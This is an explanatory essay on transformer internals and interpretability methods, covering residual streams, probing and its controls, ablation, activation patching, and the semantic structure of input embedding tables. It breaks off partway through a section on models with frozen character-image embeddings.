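# Where Meaning Is Introduced and Where It Is Maintained in Transformer Computation

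## How a transformer turns input into vectors and changes them layer by layer

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a row of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each fragment of text or patch of an image, and changes them step by step through a stack of layers. Most language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, as are many image models. A vector at the bottom of the stack identifies a piece of a word or a small square of pixels, and by the top it must contain enough information to predict a sensible next word or label the picture correctly. Somewhere in between, it comes to carry information about what the input means, for example that a run of letters names a region or that a brown patch belongs to an antelope. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, tries to find out where this happens. *Understanding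 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length.

### From a sentence to a row of vectors

Before a language model can process the sentence "Boston is a northeastern city", a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary that developers usually choose before training. Common words generally have their own token, but "northeastern" does not in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the split as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which corresponds to "north" or "east". Capitalization can also change the split. "Hawaii" becomes two tokens, while "hawaii" becomes four. If the other four words of the Boston sentence take one token each, the sentence fills eight token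 positions.

The model then looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers per vocabulary item. In the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers. Training sets those numbers and afterwards they stay fixed, so "ort" gets the same row here as in any other text where it occurs as a token. That row is the input embedding. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence.)

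### What one layer does

From here on, each position has a vector that stays the same length through all the layers, of which the largest GPT-2 has 48. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this vector. Each layer contains two blocks, attention and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network of two matrices with a simple function between them). Each block reads the stream, computes a new vector of the same length, and adds it to the stream.

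The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Suppose a head is updating the position of "astern". It takes the dot product of the query there with the key at each available position j, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one:

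weight(j) = softmax of (query · key(j)) / √d, where d is the length of a key

The head then forms the weighted sum of the values, and a fourth matrix maps the sum back to the length of the stream. In a language model of this kind, a mask restricts each position to itself and earlier ones. So "astern" can draw on "he", "ort", "n" and "Boston", and its position is the first at which the model has all of "northeastern" to work with.

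The MLP block has no such reach. It computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its length, σ is a nonlinear function (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and W₂ maps the result back. The b terms are learned constants. The block applies the same weights at every position, each in isolation. If the vector at "astern" comes to hold something about Boston, an attention head must have brought it there. The residual stream is in fact the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out for the standard design. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour: attention routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

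One more operation comes before each block. Layer normalisation takes the vector at one position, subtracts the mean of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so that doubling the whole vector would make practically no difference to what the block receives. The block works on this rescaled copy, and the stream itself goes on unscaled. (Some older transformers normalise after the addition instead, which does rescale the stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, note that normalising first is by far the more common choice in leading models.)

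Leaving normalisation out of the notation, the whole layer comes down to one line. With h(l) for the vector at some position after l layers, and h(0) for the input embedding:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

The attention term depends on the streams at this position and earlier ones, while the MLP term depends only on the stream at this position after the attention term has been added to it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every item in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. At the position of "astern", a good model gives "city" a high probability. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*). The vector at each position therefore has two conflicting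 roles, because it starts out representing one token and must end up predicting the next.

### Why addition suggests that things stay

Applying the update over and over turns the stream into a running total:

h(l) = h(0) + everything that the attention and MLP blocks have written so far at this position

Each block adds to this sum without replacing anything in it. If a block in layer 3 writes a vector that marks "northeastern" as a region, that vector is still part of the total at layer 30. Elhage and colleagues make the strong claim that information, once added, persists "unless another layer actively deletes it", which a layer does by writing the information's negative. A block can therefore read what a much earlier one wrote, with no help from the layers between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on this to draw connections between components in non-adjacent layers, and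 *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses it to explain how attention heads can recover information many layers after some block wrote it at an earlier position.

There are reasons to expect deletion, though. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first half of a 50-layer model has about a hundred MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream, so many neurons have to share the same space when they write to it. They also found hints that some components remove information. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they would subtract roughly what they detect. Some attention heads read mainly from their own position and write back roughly the reverse of what they read.

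John Hewitt raises a different worry in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. If an experimenter adds a vector v to the stream at layer 10, the stream at layer 30 will not simply be its old value plus v, because every block in between receives a different input and, being nonlinear, may write something quite different. Hewitt adds that even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of zero on every layer but the last. The running total is still correct, and the early term does remain in it, but experiments are needed, beyond the formula, to determine whether later blocks still respond to that term and whether it remains prominent after many others have been added.

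### Images instead of words

The vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), keeps nearly all of this architecture but takes images as input. It cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch of that size is a list of 768 numbers, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. The model multiplies each list by the same learned matrix and adds a vector for the patch's position to produce the patch's input embedding. The embeddings then pass through the usual alternating attention and MLP blocks, with normalisation before each block. The smallest of the three original models has 12 layers and the largest has 32.

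When a model looks up token vectors in a table, training can put whatever is useful into a token's row, whether or not it has anything to do with the token's spelling. Image input has no vocabulary and no lookup table. Its vectors come from a linear projection, which can only form weighted sums of pixel values, and this leaves far less room for meaning at the input.

Two other differences affect where information ends up. Attention in a vision transformer has no mask, so every patch can draw on every other from the first layer. The chapter *Transformers* in MIT's online computer vision textbook warns that the vector at a patch's position may then describe more than that patch. The model also has no next patch to predict, so it needs a place to combine information from the patches into an answer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a position at the front of the sequence, called the class token,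 whose starting vector is learned and doesn't represent any part of the picture. Attention gathers information there, and a small classifier predicts the label from the token's final vector. Some designs pool the vectors of all the patches instead.

### Features, and how to find them

Nobody can read 1,600 numbers one at a time and expect to learn much. The individual numbers in the stream have no special status anyway: one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and the model would behave as before. Researchers therefore look for directions. On the usual assumption, a property such as "this is a place name" corresponds to a fixed direction φ, and the dot product of φ with the stream measures how strongly the property is present. Such a property is a feature, and the stream is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

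h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation rather than a law. They cite features that researchers could not reduce to single directions, and caution that finding one direction for a concept does not show that it is the only one.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, though other mechanisms can produce the same effect.

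If the hypothesis is right, some method has to pull the overlapping directions apart, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard one. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on vectors collected from one place in the model. An encoder turns each vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions with those strengths as weights. Training minimises

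‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, so that each vector becomes a combination of a few. People then label each feature by inspecting the texts that activate it. The method has known faults. For instance, two runs from different random starting points can produce different features, and one concept may split into several features. An SAE feature is best treated as a candidate that still needs a causal test.

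### Reading the stream with the model's own output matrix

A cheaper trick needs no training at all. The unembedding normally acts only on the final vector, but it accepts any vector of the right length, so one can apply it halfway up:

logit lens of h(l) = unembedding applied to the normalised h(l)

In effect, this sets the later layers' contributions to zero. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, with examples from GPT-2. After the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", the intermediate layers predicted "oreceptor" before the later ones predicted the correct "oregressive". Typically, the predictions looked like nonsense in the earliest layers, then became words of roughly the right kind, and then came close to the final answer, often well before the last layer.

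Early vectors that look like nonsense through the lens probably have content that the lens can't decode. The unembedding suits vectors in the form that the last layer produces, and earlier layers may use other directions for the same content. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top result was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their remedy, the tuned lens, fits a small correction for each layer (a matrix and a constant vector) so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. It works much better, but it is still a tool for reading predictions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also treats the plain lens as unreliable in early layers, and *PatchLens* (2026) adds that, at any depth, the lens shows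 something of what a vector contains but not what the model goes on to use.

The original post shows how the lens can mislead. Nostalgebraist first inferred that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately, because after the first layer the decoded vectors looked nothing like the input tokens. Readers then suggested measuring the distance from the input directly, which showed a much smaller drop in similarity to the input. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257, and the rare word "plasma", which the model would later have to copy, stayed very well preserved.

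### Two questions and two simple pictures

Researchers study where a piece of meaning, such as the fact that "northeastern" names a region, first enters the vectors and what happens to it afterward. It may stay where a block wrote it, move to another position, disappear, or be computed again by later layers. To investigate, they use probes (simple decoders trained on the vectors), activation patching (copying vectors from one run into another) and ablation (removing something to see what breaks).

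On one simple view, meaning builds up steadily with depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives a version of this view as background. The stream at the first layer encodes little more than which token is present, and later layers gradually enrich it until the next token can be read off. On the rival view, meaning enters at the input and is simply preserved as each layer adds to the stream. Hardly anyone holds this view in full, but Dar and colleagues describe something partly like it, a stream that later layers often barely update and mostly pass along.

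The Boston sentence complicates both. Llama-2-7B's embedding table has no row for "northeastern", so that meaning can't simply have come in with the input. The model must also eventually use the vector at "astern" to predict "city", which may lead it to discard some of the information it had built up there.

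## What "introduced" and "maintained" can mean, and how each is tested

Before asking where the meaning of "northeastern" enters a model, we have to decide what counts as meaning. Interpretability researchers mostly use four modest kinds of meaning. Words can be similar in meaning, like "big" and "large", in which case their vectors lie close together. A vector can mark a category, such as place names. It can identify an entity, so that "the Windy City" and "Chicago" activate the same feature. It can also distinguish between senses in context, such as whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river. Researchers can check all four against labelled data or the model's behaviour.

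None of these tests settles whether a model understands anything, and philosophers disagree about what meaning is. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, compare accounts that locate a word's meaning in the contexts where it occurs, in the conditions that make sentences true, or in the inferences that speakers draw. They favour the last for language models, but a direction that tracks "region" is compatible with all three. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more willing to speak of understanding, but they require more than a correlation. By the criteria they use, a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge only if it helps cause the model's bridge-related behaviour and helps explain its success at the task. They cite a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that seems to qualify. When Anthropic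 forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Even this is the lowest of their three tiers of understanding, below a grasp of facts and of principles, and experiments that follow a feature through the layers mostly concern that tier.

### Present, readable, used

Let F be the property of naming a region. F is present in a vector if someone with unlimited computing power could work out from the vector whether F holds. It is readable if a simple decoder, such as a linear probe, can do so. It is used if changing the part of the vector that encodes F changes what the model goes on to do. F can be readable without being used, and since the model's blocks are nonlinear, the model can also use F when no linear probe finds it.

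Presence turns out to be very cheap. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show why with an argument from information theory. Let S be the whole input, R the vectors at all positions after some layer, and T a label such as a word's part of speech. The mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

is the number of bits of uncertainty about T that knowing R removes. The argument then runs:

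1. With the weights fixed, S completely determines R.
2. Processing data can't add information about T. For any function c, I(T; c(S)) ≤ I(T; S). This is the data-processing inequality.
3. So the vectors at any layer contain at most as much information about T as the input does. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, so the total can't rise from one layer to the next either.
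4. If different inputs always give different vectors, one could in principle run the computation backwards, and nothing goes missing: I(T; R) = I(T; S).

Pimentel and colleagues assumed the condition in step 4 for BERT, which processes a sentence without a mask. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved a strong form of it for masked, GPT-style models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). Given random initial weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts produce the same final vector at their last position is zero. They also compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no exceptions in any model or layer tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

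So the meaning of the Boston sentence is present at layer 30, but we learn almost nothing from this because it was already present at layer 0. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

The argument leaves room for layers to do a great deal, however. It covers the whole input, and a single position starts out with far less. The embedding of "love" doesn't settle whether the word is a noun or a verb. In "love is blind", BERT's attention can bring in the other two words and settle it at that position. If the two uses were equally common, this would add up to one bit there, while the total for the sentence stayed the same. (A masked model couldn't do this at "love", because the helpful words come later.)

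An MLP can also use associations that its weights acquired in training. For example, it can write a Paris feature into the stream when the input is "Eiffel Tower", though nothing in the spelling resembles "Paris". This adds no Shannon information, because the words already determine the answer given some knowledge of geography. But it makes the answer much easier to decode with a linear probe, which has no geographic facts built in.

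Information can also be present in a vector but hard to extract. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer vectors by adjusting a trial embedding until the model reproduced the target vector. This recovered 97.5% of prompts exactly, but took up to 2,000 optimisation steps and 10,000 candidate tokens per position, at 27.5 seconds per token. With half the steps and a fifth of the candidates, it recovered 66.9%. The search algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues is much faster, but it also has to run candidate tokens through the model. An attention head or an MLP can't run a search like this, because it gets only one pass over the vector.

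### Information for a limited reader

What's needed is a measure that depends on who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. Choose a set V of permitted decoders, each of which turns a vector x into probabilities for the label y. Then define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any decoder f in V achieves

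I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the best score without seeing x at all. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information again. If V contains only linear probes, it measures what this section has called readable.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext and the plaintext contain the same information, but decryption makes that information far easier to use for prediction. Image recognition is similar, since the pixels already determine the label and the network makes the label easy to extract.

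A single MLP can do this on a very small scale. Suppose that two numbers in the stream, a and b, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and that F holds when they differ. Anyone who sees both numbers knows F for certain, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear probe assigns a probability of one half in every case, so its usable information is 0. Now let the MLP compute

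max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

and write the result to the stream. The result is 1 exactly when F holds, and a linear probe now gets the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restates the general point: a very nonlinear encoding can be high in total information and low in usable information.

Even strong probes can miss information that vectors contain. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep MLP probes to label parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word. BERT's vectors did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the estimated mutual information put BERT 4.2% behind fastText. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, since its vectors also identify the word. With limited training data, the probes couldn't extract all the information.

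A layer introduces a feature at a position if a probe can read the feature there after that layer but not before it. Experiments can test this, but the result depends on the probe, and a nonlinear probe may well detect the feature at an earlier layer than a linear one.

### What can happen afterwards

"Maintained" needs more unpacking, because at least five things can happen to a feature once a block has written it:

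- Later blocks leave it alone. The same direction has about the same strength many layers on, and the feature is carried forward.
- It drifts. The information stays at its position, but a different direction comes to stand for it.
- An attention head moves it to another position. Strictly speaking the head makes a copy, and the original stays where it was unless something removes it.
- Later blocks erase it, so that it is no longer readable at its own position. The token erasure that Feucht and colleagues describe is a case of this.
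- A later layer recomputes it from other evidence. It is then readable even if the earlier copy has gone.

These can combine. A head might copy a feature to the end of the sentence, after which an MLP erases the original.

### Probes and their controls

A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b) from a vector h. Researchers train W and b on labelled examples, test the probe on new ones, and usually repeat this at every layer. High accuracy shows that the vector contains information that predicts the label. That information could be the labelled property itself or something correlated with it, as word frequency is with part of speech.

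The probe might also have learned the task on its own. Vectors usually identify the word, so a big enough probe can memorise a label for each word, whether or not the model has organised its vectors by that label. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising the labels. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

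A linear probe on vectors from the first layer of ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. It gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but memorised the random ones much better, so selectivity, the gap between the two scores, fell from 26.0 to 4.5. Controls can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises. The same effect could mislead anyone who uses the peak of an accuracy curve to decide where a feature is introduced.

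Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't be penalised for it. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to estimate total information. The control is still useful for finding where a model makes something easy to read, and it needn't be about words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given vector from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. When the control shuffled labels among vectors at the same position, all 50 real probes still beat their controls, so position alone can't fully explain their performance.

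A low probe score is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode a property. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions one shouldn't draw from a low score, since the probe may be too simple for the form in which the model stores the property. A high score doesn't establish that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later computation.

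### Removing and replacing

To test use, one has to intervene. The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero, but *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for such experiments, warns that this pushes vectors outside the range the model normally meets. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the feature. A more careful ablation removes one direction. If w is the direction that a probe has found, then

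h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

leaves a vector with no component along w. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated the step until linear probes did hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed equally many random directions.

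| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could easily read phrase starts (always guessing the most common label would score 59.3%), yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. When the experimenters hid the word, so that BERT had to guess it from context, removal lowered accuracy by less than a point. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe did and how much removal hurt BERT's predictions.

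The phrase result is compatible with BERT using phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed them. Barez and colleagues add that redundant copies or alternative routes can preserve behaviour after a removal. Later layers can also restore what an experimenter deletes.

Newer work finds the same gap in larger models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-14B, a concept's parent in a hierarchy was often linearly readable, but the directions that encoded it had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the vectors it reads into SAE features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False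 answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the difference shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the effect is real, but the two groups of features are not cleanly separated.

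Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, got a sharper result for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing features that contributed only to the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but barely changed the probe's score. We should expect some separation, because they chose features that mattered to only one of the two targets. They also checked only a single token, and a model might use information about toxicity in later ones.

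Activation patching replaces a vector instead of deleting part of it, so the new vector is at least one the model can produce. For example, an experimenter can run the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", copy the vector at "Tower" after layer 10 into the matching position in the Colosseum run, and let the later layers continue. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector was enough to supply the landmark's identity. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses "denoising" for copying from a clean run into a corrupted one. Copying the other way is "noising", which tests whether the original vector was necessary.

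The guide stresses that patching clean activations into a corrupted run and patching corrupted activations into a clean run test different things. Suppose the model stores two copies of a fact and needs only one. Patching either clean copy into the corrupted run restores the answer, but corrupting either copy in the clean run doesn't change it. If the model instead needs two different pieces of information, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

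Patching a whole vector shows that something at that position and layer matters, but not which feature. Copying only the component along a probe's direction narrows down the candidates. Experimenters can also repeat the patch at every layer and position to see at which layer the important information moves from one word to another.

### A feature in three numbers

A toy model shows how these methods can disagree. Its stream has three numbers at one position and passes through three layers. It starts as (0, 0, 1) for every word. If the word names a region, layer 1 adds (2, 0, 0). Otherwise, the stream stays at (0, 0, 1) through all three layers. The model's final score for "region" is the sum of the first two numbers.

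Call the first number x. In the four versions of the model:

- Layers 2 and 3 add nothing.
- Layer 2 adds (−x, x, 0), which rotates the feature into the second number.
- Layer 2 adds (−x, 0, 0), which cancels it.
- Layer 2 cancels it in the same way, and then an attention head in layer 3 finds evidence of a region at an earlier position and adds (2, 0, 0).

A fixed probe, trained after layer 1, gives "yes" when the first number exceeds 1. A per-layer probe is trained afresh after each layer. The ablation sets the first number to zero just after layer 1 and then lets the rest of the model run. For a word that does name a region, the results are:

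| Fate of the feature | Stream after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Fixed probe | Per-layer probe | Final score, intact → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | (2, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1) | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | 2 → 0 |
| Rotated | (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1), (0, 2, 1) | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes | 2 → 0 |
| Cancelled | (2, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) | yes, no, no | yes, no, no | 0 → 0 |
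| Cancelled and written again | (2, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1) | yes, no, yes | yes, no, yes | 2 → 2 |

The fixed probe alone can't distinguish a rotated feature from a cancelled one. The per-layer probe can, but it gives the same answers for a rotated feature as for an unchanged one. Those two can be distinguished by comparing the directions the probe learned at each layer, which for the rotated feature are (1, 0, 0) after layer 1 and (0, 1, 0) after layer 2.

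The ablation has no effect in the last two rows, for opposite reasons. In one, the model has discarded the feature. In the other, the final score depends entirely on the feature, but layer 3 writes a new copy of it. A second ablation, after layer 3, reveals this dependence by lowering the score from 2 to 0. Someone who probed only after layers 1 and 3 would also mistake the rewritten feature for one that had persisted throughout.

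In real models, exact cancellation should practically never erase all trace of the input, according to the result of Nikolaou and colleagues. A real stream might instead end up nearer (0.01, 0, 1), with the feature present but too faint to read among everything else.

Suppose that a head in layer 2 moves a feature by copying it to the next word, where the model makes its prediction. Ablating the feature at the original word after layer 1 ruins that prediction. After layer 2, a probe still detects the feature at the original word, but ablating it there no longer affects the prediction because the head has already copied it.

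## How much meaning the input embeddings already hold

A token's row in the embedding table is the same wherever the token occurs, so any meaning in it is there before the first layer runs. The row might work like a dictionary entry that later layers adapt to the sentence, or it might only distinguish the token from others, with attention and the MLPs supplying all the meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, connect the second possibility with "meaning eliminativism", the view in philosophy of language that people can work out what an utterance means without a stored meaning for each word. They tested this possibility on the embedding table of RoBERTa-base, an open model similar to BERT.

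### Words that end up as neighbours

Grindrod and Grindrod sorted the table's 50,265 rows into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, and read through the clusters to see what the members had in common. They discounted 74, mostly clusters of symbols and word parts. In some of the others, the words share only a grammatical category or an ending such as "-ing", but in 67 they seemed to share a meaning. The words closest to the centre of one are "mother", "father", "dad", "parents" and "mom". "Boston" is in a cluster with "Chicago", "Philadelphia" and "Toronto", and another centres on words like "northern", "southern" and "region".

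Labels chosen by eye can make clusters seem more coherent than they are. For example, the cluster they labelled "Commerce" has "transformation", "implementation" and "inception" near its centre. Their second test therefore used ratings that psychologists had collected for five properties of words: pleasantness (valence), concreteness, iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "fizzle"), taboo, and the age at which people learn the word. For each property, they sorted a cluster's rated words into bands and calculated how probable the counts would be if the words were a random sample of all rated words. They called a cluster sensitive to a property if its counts were less probable than those of practically all of 100,000 random samples. One cluster of negative words, such as "horrible" and "disgusting", has 340 words with pleasantness ratings. Of these, 79% fall in the three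 least pleasant of eight bands, compared with 18% of all rated words.

By this standard, 60 clusters were sensitive to concreteness, 36 to age of acquisition, 27 to pleasantness, 9 to iconicity and 6 to taboo. The last two results are weak. Two of the taboo clusters had only one rated word each, and Grindrod and Grindrod suspect that the iconicity result may reflect the number of syllables instead. A cluster can also track a rating indirectly, as with a cluster of medical terms that was sensitive to taboo. Still, spelling and grammar alone are unlikely to group words by how pleasant they are, so the rows of RoBERTa's embedding matrix hold some information about meaning.

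Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, found similar groups in the tables of three other models, ALBERT, T5 and Llama-3. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and ran an algorithm that looks for densely connected communities. With 75 neighbours per token, ALBERT's table split into 133 communities, including personal names and place names from particular countries. Checked against external databases, the name and place communities had an average precision (the share of members that belonged) of 0.81. Numbers also lie roughly in order. Of 203 tokens that stand for years between 1816 and 2021, 98% were among the five nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after.

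A token also has many of the same nearest neighbours in different models. Llama-3-3B and T5-3B share 20,603 tokens, and on average 66% of a token's three nearest neighbours were the same in both. The overlap between two unrelated embedding tables would be about zero.

Part of this structure may belong to the model's output rather than its input, since some models, like GPT-2, use one matrix for both. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) examined the two roles separately in the larger Llama-3 models, which have a matrix for each. They took 20,000 tokens, measured how similar every pair of embeddings was in direction, and correlated the results between models of different sizes. The correlation was high for the output matrices but low for the input matrices. They then described each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten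 nearest neighbours. For most tokens, the weights were similar across models in both the input and output matrices. Separate input matrices therefore seem to arrange close neighbours in similar ways across models, but distant words much less so.

There is some evidence that the groups affect behaviour. Khatir and colleagues replaced the rows for Indian and Pakistani names in ALBERT and T5 with random draws around a common average, then fine-tuned the models to label parts of speech. Labelling accuracy fell by at most two points, while a fairness score rose from 0.26 to 0.74 in the smallest ALBERT. But in all four models they tested, the scores before and after add up to exactly 1. They look like shares of a head-to-head comparison, in which case they don't measure how biased either version was on its own.

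### How training arranges the rows

Every row starts out random. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, worked out what moves it. An embedding can affect the output by many routes, and on the shortest one it simply stays in the residual stream until the unembedding reads it. Along that route, training pushes the row for a token α in the direction

r(α) · Uᵀφ(α)

where r(α) is how often α occurs, φ(α) lists the probability of each vocabulary item coming next after α, and U is the unembedding matrix. The product Uᵀφ(α) is an average of the unembedding vectors of the tokens that follow α, with the more frequent followers weighing more. (The full update also subtracts a term for what the model already predicts.)

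"Monday" and "Tuesday" come before many of the same words, such as "morning" and "night", so training pushes their rows in similar directions even though the formula contains nothing about calendars. A token in the vocabulary that never appears in the training text gets no such push. Lee and colleagues think that a few odd tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", have stayed close to their random starting values.

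Attention and the MLPs also bring in statistics about the rest of the context. Assuming small starting values, Yao and colleagues predict that these statistics have little influence at first and more later on. They checked this by training a model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. For 200 of the most frequent tokens, they compared the similarities between rows with the similarities between next-token distributions. The correlation rose quickly from almost zero to a peak, then declined to a stable level above zero. A richer statistic, which also records which tokens appeared earlier in the text, continued to predict the similarities between held-out tokens with low error. However, the most frequent tokens are a narrow sample and probably include few weekdays or colours.

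Yao and colleagues computed the next-token distributions of several groups of words in the training text and plotted their main directions of variation. The seven weekdays formed a ring and numbers formed a line in roughly the right order, while colours, family roles, countries and programming languages each occupied their own region. Because the plots show statistics of the text rather than learned embeddings, Yao and colleagues present them as a "possible statistical origin" of semantic structure. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also supports a statistical origin. It builds on a proof that in well-trained models, the geometry of word and context vectors follows from a matrix that records which words come after which contexts, even though training never constructs that matrix. If semantic structure does come from text statistics, that would also explain why different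 models have similar neighbourhoods, since they learn from similar text.

A model can learn orderly embeddings and still be unable to use them. In one toy task in *Context Staircase*, models had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. A model with attention but no MLP developed a clear mathematical structure in its embeddings but failed the task, while a network with a nonlinear layer in place of attention developed the structure and solved it.

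### Models that never had a semantic table

If meaning enters through the embedding table, a model without a meaningful table should perform poorly. Bochkov (2025) built such models in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*. Bochkov drew each token as a small black-and-white picture of its characters, resized the picture to a fixed square (32 by 32 pixels, for example), and read the pixels off as a list of numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then turned these lists into vectors of the required length. The vectors stayed frozen while the rest of the model trained on about 9 billion tokens. The models had 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters, and for several of them Bochkov also trained a matching model with an ordinary learned table.

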